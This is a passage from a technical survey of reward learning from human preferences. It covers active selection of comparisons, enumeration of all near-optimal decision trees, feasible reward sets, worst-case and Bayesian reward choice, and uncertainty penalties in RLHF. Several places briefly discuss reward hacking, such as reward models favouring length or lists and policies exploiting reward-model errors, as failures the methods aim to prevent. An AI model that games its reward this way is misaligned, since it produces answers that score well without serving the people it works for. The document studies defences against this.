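Suppose developers think "reward correctness" and "reward length" are equally plausible. For a long correct answer against a short wrong one, both rules give the correct answer a 73% chance of being chosen. The information gain is 0, so even a thousand such comparisons would leave the rules equally plausible. For a short correct answer against a long wrong one, "reward correctness" gives the correct answer a 73% chance and "reward length" gives it 27%, so the gain is 0.16 bits. Each choice of the correct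 answer makes "reward correctness" 2.7 times as likely relative to "reward length", and each choice of the long answer does the reverse. If one of the rules is right, 25 of these comparisons together will favour it about 99% of the time.

In the original data, one pair in five was of this kind, so developers would need about 125 random comparisons to get 25 useful ones. If only one pair in a hundred were useful, they would need about 2,500. A comparison provides much less information when the models nearly agree, only 0.007 bits for the two weighted models, which predict 55% and 45%.

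Measured reductions in the number of comparisons needed vary widely. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons each. Of the rules for selecting comparisons, which included simple disagreement, only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five.

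*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which two language-model answers to label, using another language model as the judge. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

| How the pair was chosen | Policy's average score | Reward model's score on RewardBench 2 |
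|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced worse policies than random choice and did not clearly improve the reward model. Choosing pairs with a large plausible difference in quality worked much better. With that method or a similar one, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues think these pairs help because their labels are less noisy, which is a different benefit from separating rival models.

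*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) has the largest reported reduction in labels. It matched the results of ordinary RLHF on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. The method uses the reward model's estimated uncertainty to guide exploration, but it also updates the reward model and policy as new choices arrive and changes how the policy learns. We therefore can't tell how much of the reduction came from choosing better comparisons.

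*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) most directly tests whether this approach prevents causal confusion. In some of its grid tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so a reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. With the same number of comparisons, choosing pairs by information gain was often statistically indistinguishable from standard RLHF. A method that also placed each new trajectory in a complete ranking had a higher average return on five of the six tasks, but the evidence is modest because there were only five runs per task.

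Disagreement among the candidate models also can't reveal a fault they all share, such as the preference for lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles. Someone who noticed that preference while inspecting one of the models could ask annotators to compare a list with an equally good paragraph.

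## Listing and summarising all the good trees

A single reward tree may be an arbitrary pick from many that fit equally well, so an inspector could ask to see all of them. Training more trees with new seeds or resampled data won't show them all, because the algorithm can keep returning the same few. Some algorithms can now list every good tree when the trees are small, but researchers designed them for ordinary prediction tasks, where each example has its own right answer, unlike in preference data.

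### How TreeFARMS finds every good tree

The obstacle is the number of possible trees. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, quote a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ for trees of depth four with 20 yes-or-no features to choose from. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to find the complete set of good trees without building every possible tree. It gives each tree t a score, and lower scores are better:

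$$\text{Obj}(t) = \frac{\text{mistakes}(t)}{n} + \lambda H_t$$

Here n is the number of training examples, H_t is the number of leaves, and λ is a penalty for each leaf, which favours small trees. A tree is good if its score is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest score, so ε sets the tolerance as a percentage of the lowest score.

The 20 landing clips from the discussion of tree instability make a small example. People liked all nine slow, upright landings, two of the three slow, tilted ones, one of the two fast, upright ones, and none of the six fast, tilted ones. Suppose a tree has to predict whether people liked a clip, each leaf costs 0.05 (the same as one mistake), and the tolerance is 25%. The best tree scores 0.20, so a good tree can score up to 0.25. There are four:

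| Tree | Mistakes | Leaves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Tilt only | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Speed, then tilt for fast clips | 2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Tilt, then speed for tilted clips | 2 | 3 | 0.25 |

The two trees with three leaves have their questions in a different order, but both predict that people like everything except a fast, tilted landing.

TreeFARMS builds trees piece by piece and discards a partial tree as soon as no way of finishing it could be good enough. Suppose it has split the clips by tilt and predicts "disliked" for all the tilted ones. That makes two mistakes, which add 0.10 to the score, and the two leaves add another 0.10. The upright clips have no prediction yet, but they include two fast landings with identical features, and people liked only one of them. Every possible tree gets at least one of these wrong, so the score will be at least 0.25. The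 tilt-only tree is just good enough. Splitting the upright clips would add a leaf and raise the score to at least 0.30, which is too high, so TreeFARMS can discard every tree that keeps this tilted leaf and makes that split.

Storing the good trees is another problem, because there may be millions of them. A tree's score is the sum of the scores of its two sides, so TreeFARMS can group subtrees that cover the same examples and have the same score, then store each group once. Xin and colleagues give a toy problem with ten training examples, in which the first split has five possible subtrees on the left and three on the right, making 15 combinations. The left subtrees have only three different scores and the right ones two, so TreeFARMS checks six sums instead of 15 trees. It finds 14 good trees and stores them as three groups.

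The number of good trees varies enormously. With a charge of 0.01 per leaf and a tolerance of 10% (15% for the voting records), TreeFARMS found approximately:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Good trees | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional voting records | 435 | 32 | 1 | 17 seconds |
| FICO credit risk | 10,459 | 17 | 81,000 | 64 minutes |
| COMPAS reoffending | 6,907 | 12 | 265,000 | 3 seconds |
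| Monk2 (a standard test problem) | 169 | 11 | 106 million | 46 seconds |
| Coupons for expensive restaurants | 1,417 | 15 | 440 million | 5 minutes |

The count also depends heavily on the settings. Halving the penalty per leaf and raising the tolerance to 15% gives about a trillion good trees for COMPAS. Retraining would have found very few of the good trees. In the three seconds that TreeFARMS took to list the 265,000 COMPAS trees, training random forests produced only about 200.

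An inspector can't read 265,000 trees but can search them. Xin and colleagues give examples such as finding the smallest trees above a given accuracy, or the trees that use one feature but not two others. With reward trees, an inspector could check whether any good tree doesn't use answer length.

A complete list also makes tree instability less of a problem. Xin and colleagues proved that if developers remove K of the n examples, the new best tree is still on the original list as long as

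$$\epsilon \ge \frac{2K}{n \cdot \text{Obj}^*}$$

where Obj* is the lowest score on the full data. With 10,000 examples and a lowest score of 0.30, a tolerance of 6.7% is enough to cover the removal of any 100 examples. Developers who deleted some faulty labels and found the new best tree would get one that the inspector had already been able to see. The guarantee doesn't cover a completely new set of examples.

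### Faster searches and finer measurements

TreeFARMS needs a tolerance set in advance, and a poor guess can produce one tree or a trillion. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) removed this problem by listing trees from best to worst, so an inspector can stop after the best 100. At each split, the algorithm keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side and works out the next-best combination only when it needs one. If the left subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40 and the right ones 0.10 and 0.32, it returns 0.20 first, then 0.42, then 0.50. In tests on 30 datasets, SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used up to ten times less memory.

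Arslan and colleagues also checked how many trees an analyst needs to see which features matter. They removed one feature at a time, searched again, and measured how much worse the best trees became. With just the best tree, the five most important features closely matched those from the best 10,000 trees on 19 of 29 datasets. With the best 100 trees, they matched on 26. Full feature rankings agreed well on only five datasets with one tree and 17 with 100. A short list of trees may therefore be enough to find the main features, but it is less reliable for the minor ones, where a fault in a reward model could easily go unnoticed.

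PRAXIS, the algorithm that Heile and colleagues introduced in June 2026, saves much more time by giving up the guarantee of finding every good tree. For each possible split, it uses a quick method to build a decent subtree on each side, and discards the split if the subtrees' total score is too high. This can lose good trees when the quick method misses a much better subtree. The table shows some of the running times that Heile and colleagues report for trees of depth five with a 3% tolerance. A dash means that the algorithm ran out of memory or didn't finish within 90 hours.

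| Dataset | Examples | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11 million | 84 | – | – | 40 minutes |

Where a complete list was available for comparison, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the good trees on average, and often all of them. Every tree it returns is within the chosen limit. An inspector can therefore trust PRAXIS when it finds a good tree with a particular rule, but can't be sure that no such tree exists when it finds none.

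TreeFARMS, SORTeD and PRAXIS all need yes-or-no features, so developers first have to choose thresholds for measurements such as altitude (for example, "below 50"). If they leave out an important threshold, none of the listed trees can contain it. This could easily happen with reward trees for flying, which split on distances, speeds and angles.

In August 2026, Heile, McTavish and colleagues published *ArborEnum*, an algorithm that can consider every threshold in the data. It uses the fact that moving a threshold past k examples changes the best possible number of mistakes by at most k. If a split at an altitude of 50 leads to at least ten mistakes too many, any threshold that moves fewer than ten examples to the other side must also fail, so the algorithm can skip it. On a bike-sharing dataset, ArborEnum found the complete list in 23 minutes, compared with 24 hours for SORTeD. An approximate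 version took eight seconds.

The researchers also started with a few thresholds and gradually added more, which increased both the number of good trees and the number of examples on which their predictions conflicted. The important features usually appeared early, while the conflicts took longer to show up. An inspector who uses only a few thresholds could therefore identify the right features but underestimate how much the good trees' predictions conflict.

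### Checking a conclusion without a list

An inspector with a specific question may not need a list. In the landing example, the lowest-scoring tree that predicts people will like a fast, tilted landing is a single leaf that predicts they will like everything. It makes eight mistakes and scores 0.45, which is 125% above the best score. At any tolerance below 125%, every good tree therefore predicts that people will dislike such a landing. The prediction for a slow, tilted landing is much less secure, because the tilt-only tree counts as good once the tolerance reaches 25%, and it predicts the opposite of the best tree.

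*Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (Bonasera and Pisinger, 2026) applies this approach to business decisions, such as how much chicken a restaurant should order. Its trees predict quantities instead of categories. A tree affects the order for a new day only through the past days in the same leaf as the new day. The algorithm searches for groups of past days that would make an order too costly. For each group, it calculates the lowest score of any tree with that group as a leaf. It then chooses the order that stays within a cost target for the widest range of good trees.

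On data from a Stuttgart restaurant, these orders tolerated 17.6% more added prediction error than orders based on the best tree alone. Their average cost was 8.3% lower on the worst 10% of days and not significantly different overall.

An inspector could use a similar search to check that no good reward tree gives a high reward to a particular dangerous action. But each check covers a single input, so the inspector has to think of the dangerous action first.

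### What the good trees have in common

The most common way to summarise a set of trees is to measure how much each tree relies on each feature. To do this, analysts scramble one feature by giving each example the value from another example chosen at random, then see how much worse the tree's predictions become. The model reliance of tree f on feature j is

$$MR_j(f) = \frac{L(f \text{ with feature } j \text{ scrambled})}{L(f)}$$

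where L is the loss, such as the number of mistakes. A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature makes no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the loss. Some researchers subtract the two losses instead of dividing them, so that 0 means no reliance. Xin and colleagues add the charge for leaves to both losses.

The speed-only tree for landings makes two mistakes. Since 60% of the clips are slow, the tree predicts "liked" for a random 60% of clips once we scramble speed. On average it then gets 40% of the 12 liked clips wrong and 60% of the eight disliked ones, which makes 9.6 mistakes. Its reliance on speed is 9.6 / 2, or 4.80. The same calculation for the other good trees gives:

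| Tree | Reliance on speed | Reliance on tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 4.80 | 1.00 |
| Tilt only | 1.00 | 3.27 |
| Both questions, in either order | 3.00 | 2.65 |

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting the lowest and highest reliance across all the good models, a range they call model class reliance. In this example the range is 1.00 to 4.80 for speed and 1.00 to 3.27 for tilt. Both ranges start at 1, so for each feature, some good trees use it and others don't. If the tolerance were 10%, the speed-only tree would be the only good one. The range for speed would then be 4.80 to 4.80, and the inspector could say that every good tree uses speed.

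Developers can use the range to check whether switching reward trees would avoid a bad feature, such as answer length. If only some good trees rely on length, they can pick one that doesn't, but if all of them do, no tree on the list will help.

Both results occur in real datasets. When Xin and colleagues predicted who would accept a coupon for a bar, every good tree relied most on how often the person went to bars. In the COMPAS data, some good trees relied heavily on prior offences.

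A range for each feature can't show how the features trade off against each other. The ranges for speed and tilt both start at 1, which could wrongly suggest that some good tree ignores both. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2020) instead plot each good model as a point, with one axis for each feature. In the landing example, the points slope downwards because the trees that rely less on speed rely more on tilt. This pattern is common when two features are closely related, such as the distance to another aircraft and the horizontal distance to it. An inspector who saw only the ranges might conclude that neither distance was essential, even though every good tree needed one or the other.

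Model reliance has other limits for someone inspecting a reward. It doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, so a tree that rewards length can get the same value as one that penalises it. It is also an average over the data, so if a harmful rule affects one clip in 1,000, scrambling the feature that the rule uses may barely change the total loss. The inspector would have a better chance of finding the rule by searching the list for trees that contain it.

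### When the set itself changes

The summary "every good tree uses speed" can depend on a single clip, so it may not reflect a fact about people's preferences. With a 10% tolerance, the speed-only tree is the only good tree. If people had disliked one more of the slow, tilted landings, the tilt-only tree would score 0.20 and the speed-only tree 0.25. The tilt-only tree would then be the only good one, so no good tree would use speed.

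Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, show that this happens with larger sets too. They drew 500 resamples from a dataset of 124 examples and found all the good trees for each. The number of good trees per resample ranged from ten to more than 10,000. Reliance on one feature, measured as a difference, ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range suggests that the feature is optional, while the second suggests that every good tree relies on it.

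Their solution is to combine the results from all the resamples. For each resample b, they find the set of good trees R_b and calculate the share whose reliance on feature j is at most k. They then average these shares:

$$RID_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : MR_j(f) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}\right]$$

Each resample has equal weight, however many good trees it produces. If half the resamples resembled the original landing data and half the changed version, the distribution of reliance on speed, with a 10% tolerance, would put half its weight on zero and half on high values. This describes the evidence better than saying that every good tree uses speed.

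These shares come from counting trees within each resample, and several trees can express the same rule, so a share isn't the probability that a feature matters to people. In the original landing example with a 25% tolerance, three of the four good trees use tilt, but two of those make identical predictions. Donnelly and colleagues prove that their method approaches the true importance of each feature, but only if models that match the true process closely in loss also match it closely in importance. The ten comparisons of factual answers cast doubt on that assumption for preference data, because "reward correctness" and "reward length" have exactly the same loss but rely on entirely different features.

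### Why comparisons are harder

The experiments in this section all use ordinary prediction data, such as reoffending records or restaurant demand, and none lists the good reward trees for a preference dataset. The algorithms also can't simply switch to comparisons, for a technical reason.

In an ordinary task, each example ends up in one leaf, and its loss depends only on the prediction in that leaf. So an algorithm can find the best subtree for the slow clips without knowing what the tree predicts for the fast ones. Bonasera and Pisinger use this property to optimise each branch separately. With comparisons, the loss depends on the difference between two rewards, which often come from different leaves.

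Suppose a reward tree has one leaf for slow landings and one for fast landings, and people prefer the slow landing in nine of ten comparisons with a fast one. The table shows the average log loss under the Bradley-Terry model when the slow leaf has a reward of 2.2.

| Reward for slow landings | Reward for fast landings | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.693 |
| 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.085 |

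The same slow leaf belongs to the best possible tree in the first row and a terrible one in the last. That leaf has no score of its own, so TreeFARMS would have no score to store for that side of the tree or to add to the other side's. The problem is worse when people compare whole trajectories, because each trajectory can pass through many leaves. The rewards can also take any value, so even a single set of questions gives infinitely many good trees that differ slightly in their rewards. A useful list would have to either include each set of questions once, with its best-fitting rewards, or round the rewards.

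A complete list may still be possible. An algorithm could discard some partial trees because certain losses are unavoidable. For example, if a tree can't distinguish two clips, the loss on that comparison is always 0.693. But the algorithm would have to track comparisons between branches, so it would lose much of the efficiency of treating each branch separately.

### Turning comparisons into ordinary data

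One workaround is to estimate a score for each item first and then fit the tree to those scores. The reward trees described earlier already start by estimating a return for each trajectory. Each item then has its own target, so its squared error depends on only one leaf. SORTeD can list good trees for this kind of problem, and Arslan and colleagues tested it on several datasets with numerical targets.

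The list contains the trees that best fit the estimated scores, which may not be the trees that best fit the comparisons. Suppose two landings have estimated scores of 1.0 and 0.8. One tree gives them 1.1 and 0.7, and another gives both 0.9. The two trees have the same squared error, but the first doubles the gap between the landings and the second removes it.

The estimated scores can also be misleading. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an item that wins all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting score, so its estimate depends on whatever limit the developers impose. If no comparisons connect two groups of items, the gap between the groups is arbitrary too, but a tree would fit it as if it were real. This would be a serious problem for chatbot data, where annotators usually compare only answers to the same prompt.

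Developers could reduce these problems by listing trees with a generous tolerance, calculating each tree's loss on the original comparisons, and keeping only those that still fit well. Every remaining tree would be good, but the first list might leave out some good trees. To measure how much the results depend on the particular comparisons, developers would also have to resample the comparisons and re-estimate the scores each time.

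Another workaround is to treat each comparison as a single example. Li's tree for language models does this, using the differences between two answers' ratings to predict which answer people prefer. Each comparison reaches one leaf, so the existing algorithms could list all the good trees of this kind. However, a tree that predicts preferences doesn't always define a reward.

Suppose a tree prefers the more helpful answer if the helpfulness ratings differ by more than 1, and otherwise prefers the shorter answer. Answer A is rated 2.0 for helpfulness and is the longest, B is rated 1.2 and is shorter, and C is rated 0.4 and is the shortest. The tree prefers B to A and C to B because they are shorter, but prefers A to C because A is more helpful. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so developers couldn't use the tree to give each answer a consistent reward.

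For very small trees, developers can avoid both workarounds and try every combination of questions. Once they have fixed the questions, finding the best rewards for the leaves is an ordinary logistic regression. Ten yes-or-no features give about 5.3 million trees of depth three or less, which is a large but manageable number of regressions.

CartPole would be a good first test. Kalra and Brown's tree ignored the cart's position, and they didn't check whether other trees did too. With 20 possible thresholds for the pole's angle and 20 for the cart's position, there are about 64,000 trees of depth two or less. If every good tree ignored the position, developers would know that retraining on the same comparisons wouldn't help. If some good trees included the limits of the track, developers could use one of those instead.

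## Acting on a set of plausible rewards

Nobody can list all the good neural networks, and even with a complete list of good trees, developers have to pick one before they can train a policy. They could instead look for a policy that does reasonably well under every plausible reward. To do that, they have to decide which rewards count as plausible and how much weight to give each one when the rewards conflict.

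### Every reward that fits the evidence

Researchers first defined such sets for inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm watches an expert act and works out what reward the expert is pursuing. As Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli explain in *Reward Compatibility* (2025), infinitely many rewards fit the expert's behaviour, however long the algorithm watches. Metelli and colleagues therefore proposed in 2021 that it should look for all of them. Their feasible reward set contains every reward r under which the expert's policy is optimal:

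$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : J^{\pi_E}(r) = J^*(r) \,\}$$

Here J^{π_E}(r) is the average total reward the expert's policy earns under r, and J*(r) is the most any policy could earn. The set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes the corresponding set for comparisons between trajectories. When a person prefers one trajectory to another, the set keeps only the rewards that give the preferred trajectory at least as high a return. Each further comparison adds a constraint, so the set can shrink but never grow.

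This definition doesn't allow for mistakes. Take the ten comparisons of factual answers, and consider rewards that are weighted sums of correctness and length. Choosing the short correct answer requires the weight on correctness to be at least as large as the weight on length, and choosing the long wrong answer requires the reverse. The annotator did both, so only rewards with equal weights are feasible, which excludes both "reward correctness" and "reward length". If the annotator chose the long wrong answer by mistake, the feasible set may exclude what people want. The set of good models allows for such mistakes because it can include rewards that get some comparisons wrong.

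Lazzati and Metelli also give a version in which the reward has to match the Bradley-Terry probability of each preference. This version allows for inconsistent choices, but a single choice isn't enough to determine the probability.

### Grading rewards instead of listing them

Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set can require watching the expert in every possible state. Suppose there are a million rooms, each with a green button and a red one. Pressing red is worth 0, and pressing green is worth the same unknown amount in every room. If the expert always presses green, any amount of zero or more is feasible. If the expert presses red in just one room, zero is the only feasible amount. An algorithm that hasn't watched the expert in that room can't tell which of these sets is right.

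Driving has far too many states for that. The set also contains infinitely many rewards, so no program could list them all for an inspector to read.

Another drawback is that every reward outside the feasible set counts as equally wrong. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, someone chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another gives 1 to the cake and 0 to the other two. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so the feasible set excludes both, although the first is nearly right.

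Their replacement is to measure how far the expert falls short of the best policy under a given reward:

$$\bar{C}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r)$$

The shortfall is 0.01 for the first reward and 1 for the second. Developers choose a threshold and submit a reward. The algorithm then estimates both terms and reports whether their difference is below the threshold. If the environment and the rewards are linear in a known list of features, the amount of data the algorithm needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The tradeoff is that developers accept some rewards that don't fit exactly.

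An inspector can easily understand this result, and could also submit a readable reward tree and read the tree itself. But passing the test is weak evidence that a reward is right. A reward of zero for everything passes perfectly. A reward that gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the soup and 0 to the cake has a shortfall of 0.01, the same as the reward that favours cake. The person's choice of a muffin doesn't show whether they prefer cake to soup.

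The obvious way to find out is to take away the muffin and see what the person chooses. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generalizes this idea with an algorithm that chooses which environments to observe the expert in, so that the learned reward will carry over to others. The method assumes the expert would act near-optimally in any of these environments.

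When developers have only recordings and can't try anything new, they may not know where an untried action leads, and the expert's shortfall can depend on where it leads. Lazzati and colleagues construct a case in which the shortfall could be either 0 or 1 even with unlimited recordings. For such cases they calculate the best and worst values consistent with the data.

### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

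Human experts rarely act optimally. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, let each demonstrator k fall short of the best policy by up to a declared amount ε_k. They keep only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : J^*(r) - J^{\pi_k}(r) \le \epsilon_k \text{ for every } k \,\}$$

They proved that the remaining rewards can come close to making the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' combined behaviour covers enough of the task.

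To test this, the researchers built a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and ignored the rest. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward, where 0 means that the reward makes this policy optimal. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the average shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy learning, a standard method that fits one reward to all the demonstrations together, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

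They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool and made errors with the others. With all five demonstrators, their model preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The declared limits are the weak point. A limit that is too strict excludes the true reward from the set, while one that is too loose excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown limits. In small environments the calculation is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently, but the grid already needs 2,000 reward values, one for each of five actions in 400 squares. For the language model, Kim and colleagues replaced the exact constraints with penalties during training.

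A person could read the list of demonstrators and limits, but not a set of rewards in 2,000 dimensions. The method also ends by choosing the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. An inspector who reads only that reward still sees just one of the many rewards that fit.

### Choosing for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli point out that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. They propose using the whole set:

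1. Turn each piece of feedback into a constraint, and keep all the rewards that satisfy every constraint.
2. Decide what the reward is for, and define the loss L(r, x) from choosing option x if r is the true reward. When the options are policies, the loss is regret.
3. For each option, find the largest loss under any reward in the set.
4. Choose the option whose largest loss is smallest:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x)$$

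5. If even that loss is too large, collect more feedback.

Suppose strong wind prevents a spacecraft from landing both slowly and upright. Two rewards fit people's comparisons. One gives most weight to low speed, the other to low tilt. The table shows three policies' returns under each reward. A policy's regret is the best policy's return, which is 10 under either reward, minus its own return.

| Policy | Return if speed matters most | Return if tilt matters most | Largest regret | Average regret |
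|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest landing | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Most upright landing | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The worst-case rule selects the compromise, which never loses more than 4. If the two rewards are equally likely, the slowest landing has the lowest average regret, but it loses 6 if tilt matters most. If the chance that tilt matters most is above about 57%, the most upright landing is best on average. The compromise is not best on average under any probabilities, so developers who choose it accept a higher average regret to limit their worst-case loss.

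If developers can choose a landing at random, they can do slightly better than the compromise. Using the slowest landing 57% of the time and the most upright one 43% of the time limits expected regret to about 3.4 under either reward, though the regret from a single landing could still be 6 or 8.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It searches the feasible set for the rewards that make this difference largest and smallest, then returns the midpoint of the two differences. The estimate can be off by at most half the distance between them.

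In one example, a fictional person, Alice, values passing a ball, a square and a triangle on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm has only six pieces of feedback, not these values, and must estimate how much Alice prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. Among the rewards that fit the feedback, this difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. An arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

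The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't even establish which policy Alice prefers. Someone who read only one reward from the set would not know that. They could learn more by reading the two rewards at the extremes, each of which has three numbers here.

Rob-ReL finds those extremes reliably because its constraints and objective have a convenient mathematical form. The computation it needs grows with the number of states and actions, so it wouldn't be practical for text. Its guarantee also holds only if the true reward satisfies every constraint, so a single mistaken comparison can invalidate it.

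If developers want a single reward instead of a policy, the worst-case rule chooses the one that minimizes the greatest distance to any reward in the set. Lazzati and Metelli show that this central reward may lie outside the set, so an inspector could be reading a reward that doesn't fit the feedback.

### Giving each reward a probability

The worst-case rule gives an absurd reward as much influence as a sensible one, as long as both fit. Bayesian reward learning instead starts with a probability for each reward, called the prior, and updates it using the data D:

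$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(D \mid r)\, P(r)$$

Ramachandran and Amir applied this to demonstrations in 2007 and chose the option with the lowest average loss under the updated probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli note that Brown, Niekum and Petrik extended the approach in 2020 with risk measures, which let developers give more weight to bad outcomes.

"Reward correctness" and "reward length" explain the ten comparisons equally well, so the update doesn't change their relative probabilities. Someone who started at 50% for each stays there, and someone who started at 90% for correctness stays at 90%. If the annotator then chose another short correct answer over a long wrong one, the first person's probability for correctness would rise to 73% and the second's to 96%. A reader can therefore see how much of the final confidence came from outside knowledge, expressed in the prior, and how much came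 from the comparisons.

Exact updating is impractical for a large language model, so researchers use approximations. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four:

- an ensemble of small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model;
- an ensemble of lightweight adjustments to the whole language model, known as LoRA adapters;
- a single model run several times with random parts switched off;
- a Bayesian update of only the final layer's weights.

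The last of these has a simple formula. If Δz is the difference between two answers' features, the uncertainty about the difference in their rewards is

$$u = \sqrt{\Delta z^\top H^{-1} \Delta z}, \qquad H = \sum_i \Delta z_i \Delta z_i^\top + \lambda I$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons and λ is the strength of the prior. In the ten comparisons, with correctness and length as the features and a negligible λ, the uncertainty is 0.35 for a long correct answer against a short wrong one. For a short correct answer against a long wrong one it is 0.71. The method is therefore twice as uncertain about the pairs on which the two rules disagree.

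The researchers trained reward models on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. Each method gave every answer a range of plausible scores, and a prediction counted as confident if the ranges of the two answers being compared didn't overlap. The researchers ranked methods higher when more of their correct predictions and fewer of their wrong ones were confident.

The Bayesian final layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

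These methods can miss plausible rewards because each one derives every version of the reward from the same starting model. Christian and colleagues found that the starting model can determine whether a reward model favours "love" or "freedom", and varying the final layer would not reveal that another starting model leads to the opposite preference. *RewardUQ* measured uncertainty only on a fixed benchmark and didn't train policies, so its results don't show whether the estimates stay useful when a policy starts producing unusual answers.

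These methods add a range to the score, but the network that produces it is still opaque. Duan, Rong and colleagues try to make the score itself more interpretable in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). Their model adds up a small number of active factors, none of which can be negative, and keeps a probability distribution over both the factors and their weights. Someone still has to work out what each factor responds to. Because the model can only add points, it can penalise padding only by giving padded answers fewer points elsewhere, so a reader wouldn't find a separate penalty factor.

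### Turning disagreement into a penalty

Once developers have several scores for an answer, they need a single number to train the policy on. They usually take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three come from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

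The average is over the plausible scores for that answer. The formula gives low scores extra weight, and β controls how much. As β grows, the result approaches the mean, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it 0. The mean is 1.6 and the minimum is 0.

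| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.96 |

The two versions agree when β is large. When β is 0.1, the variance penalty pushes the result far below the lowest score any model gave, because the scores form two clusters instead of a bell curve.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for this formula as for the penalty on drifting from the starting policy, which saves developers from tuning another setting. They acknowledge that the two serve different purposes and needn't be equal. Reversing both minus signs in the full formula turns the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus. With β at 0.5, the answer would then get 1.89 points, more than the mean. Developers therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether uncertainty should count against an answer, but those who worry about the policy exploiting errors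 have a reason to make it a penalty.

Taking the minimum for each answer is also more cautious than Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule. Suppose one model gives answer A 2 points and answer B none, and another model does the reverse. A policy that gives each answer half the time earns 1 point on average under either model, so the worst-case rule scores it 1. Taking the minimum for each answer scores it 0, because the minimum can use a different model for each answer, while the worst-case rule scores the whole policy under one model at a time.

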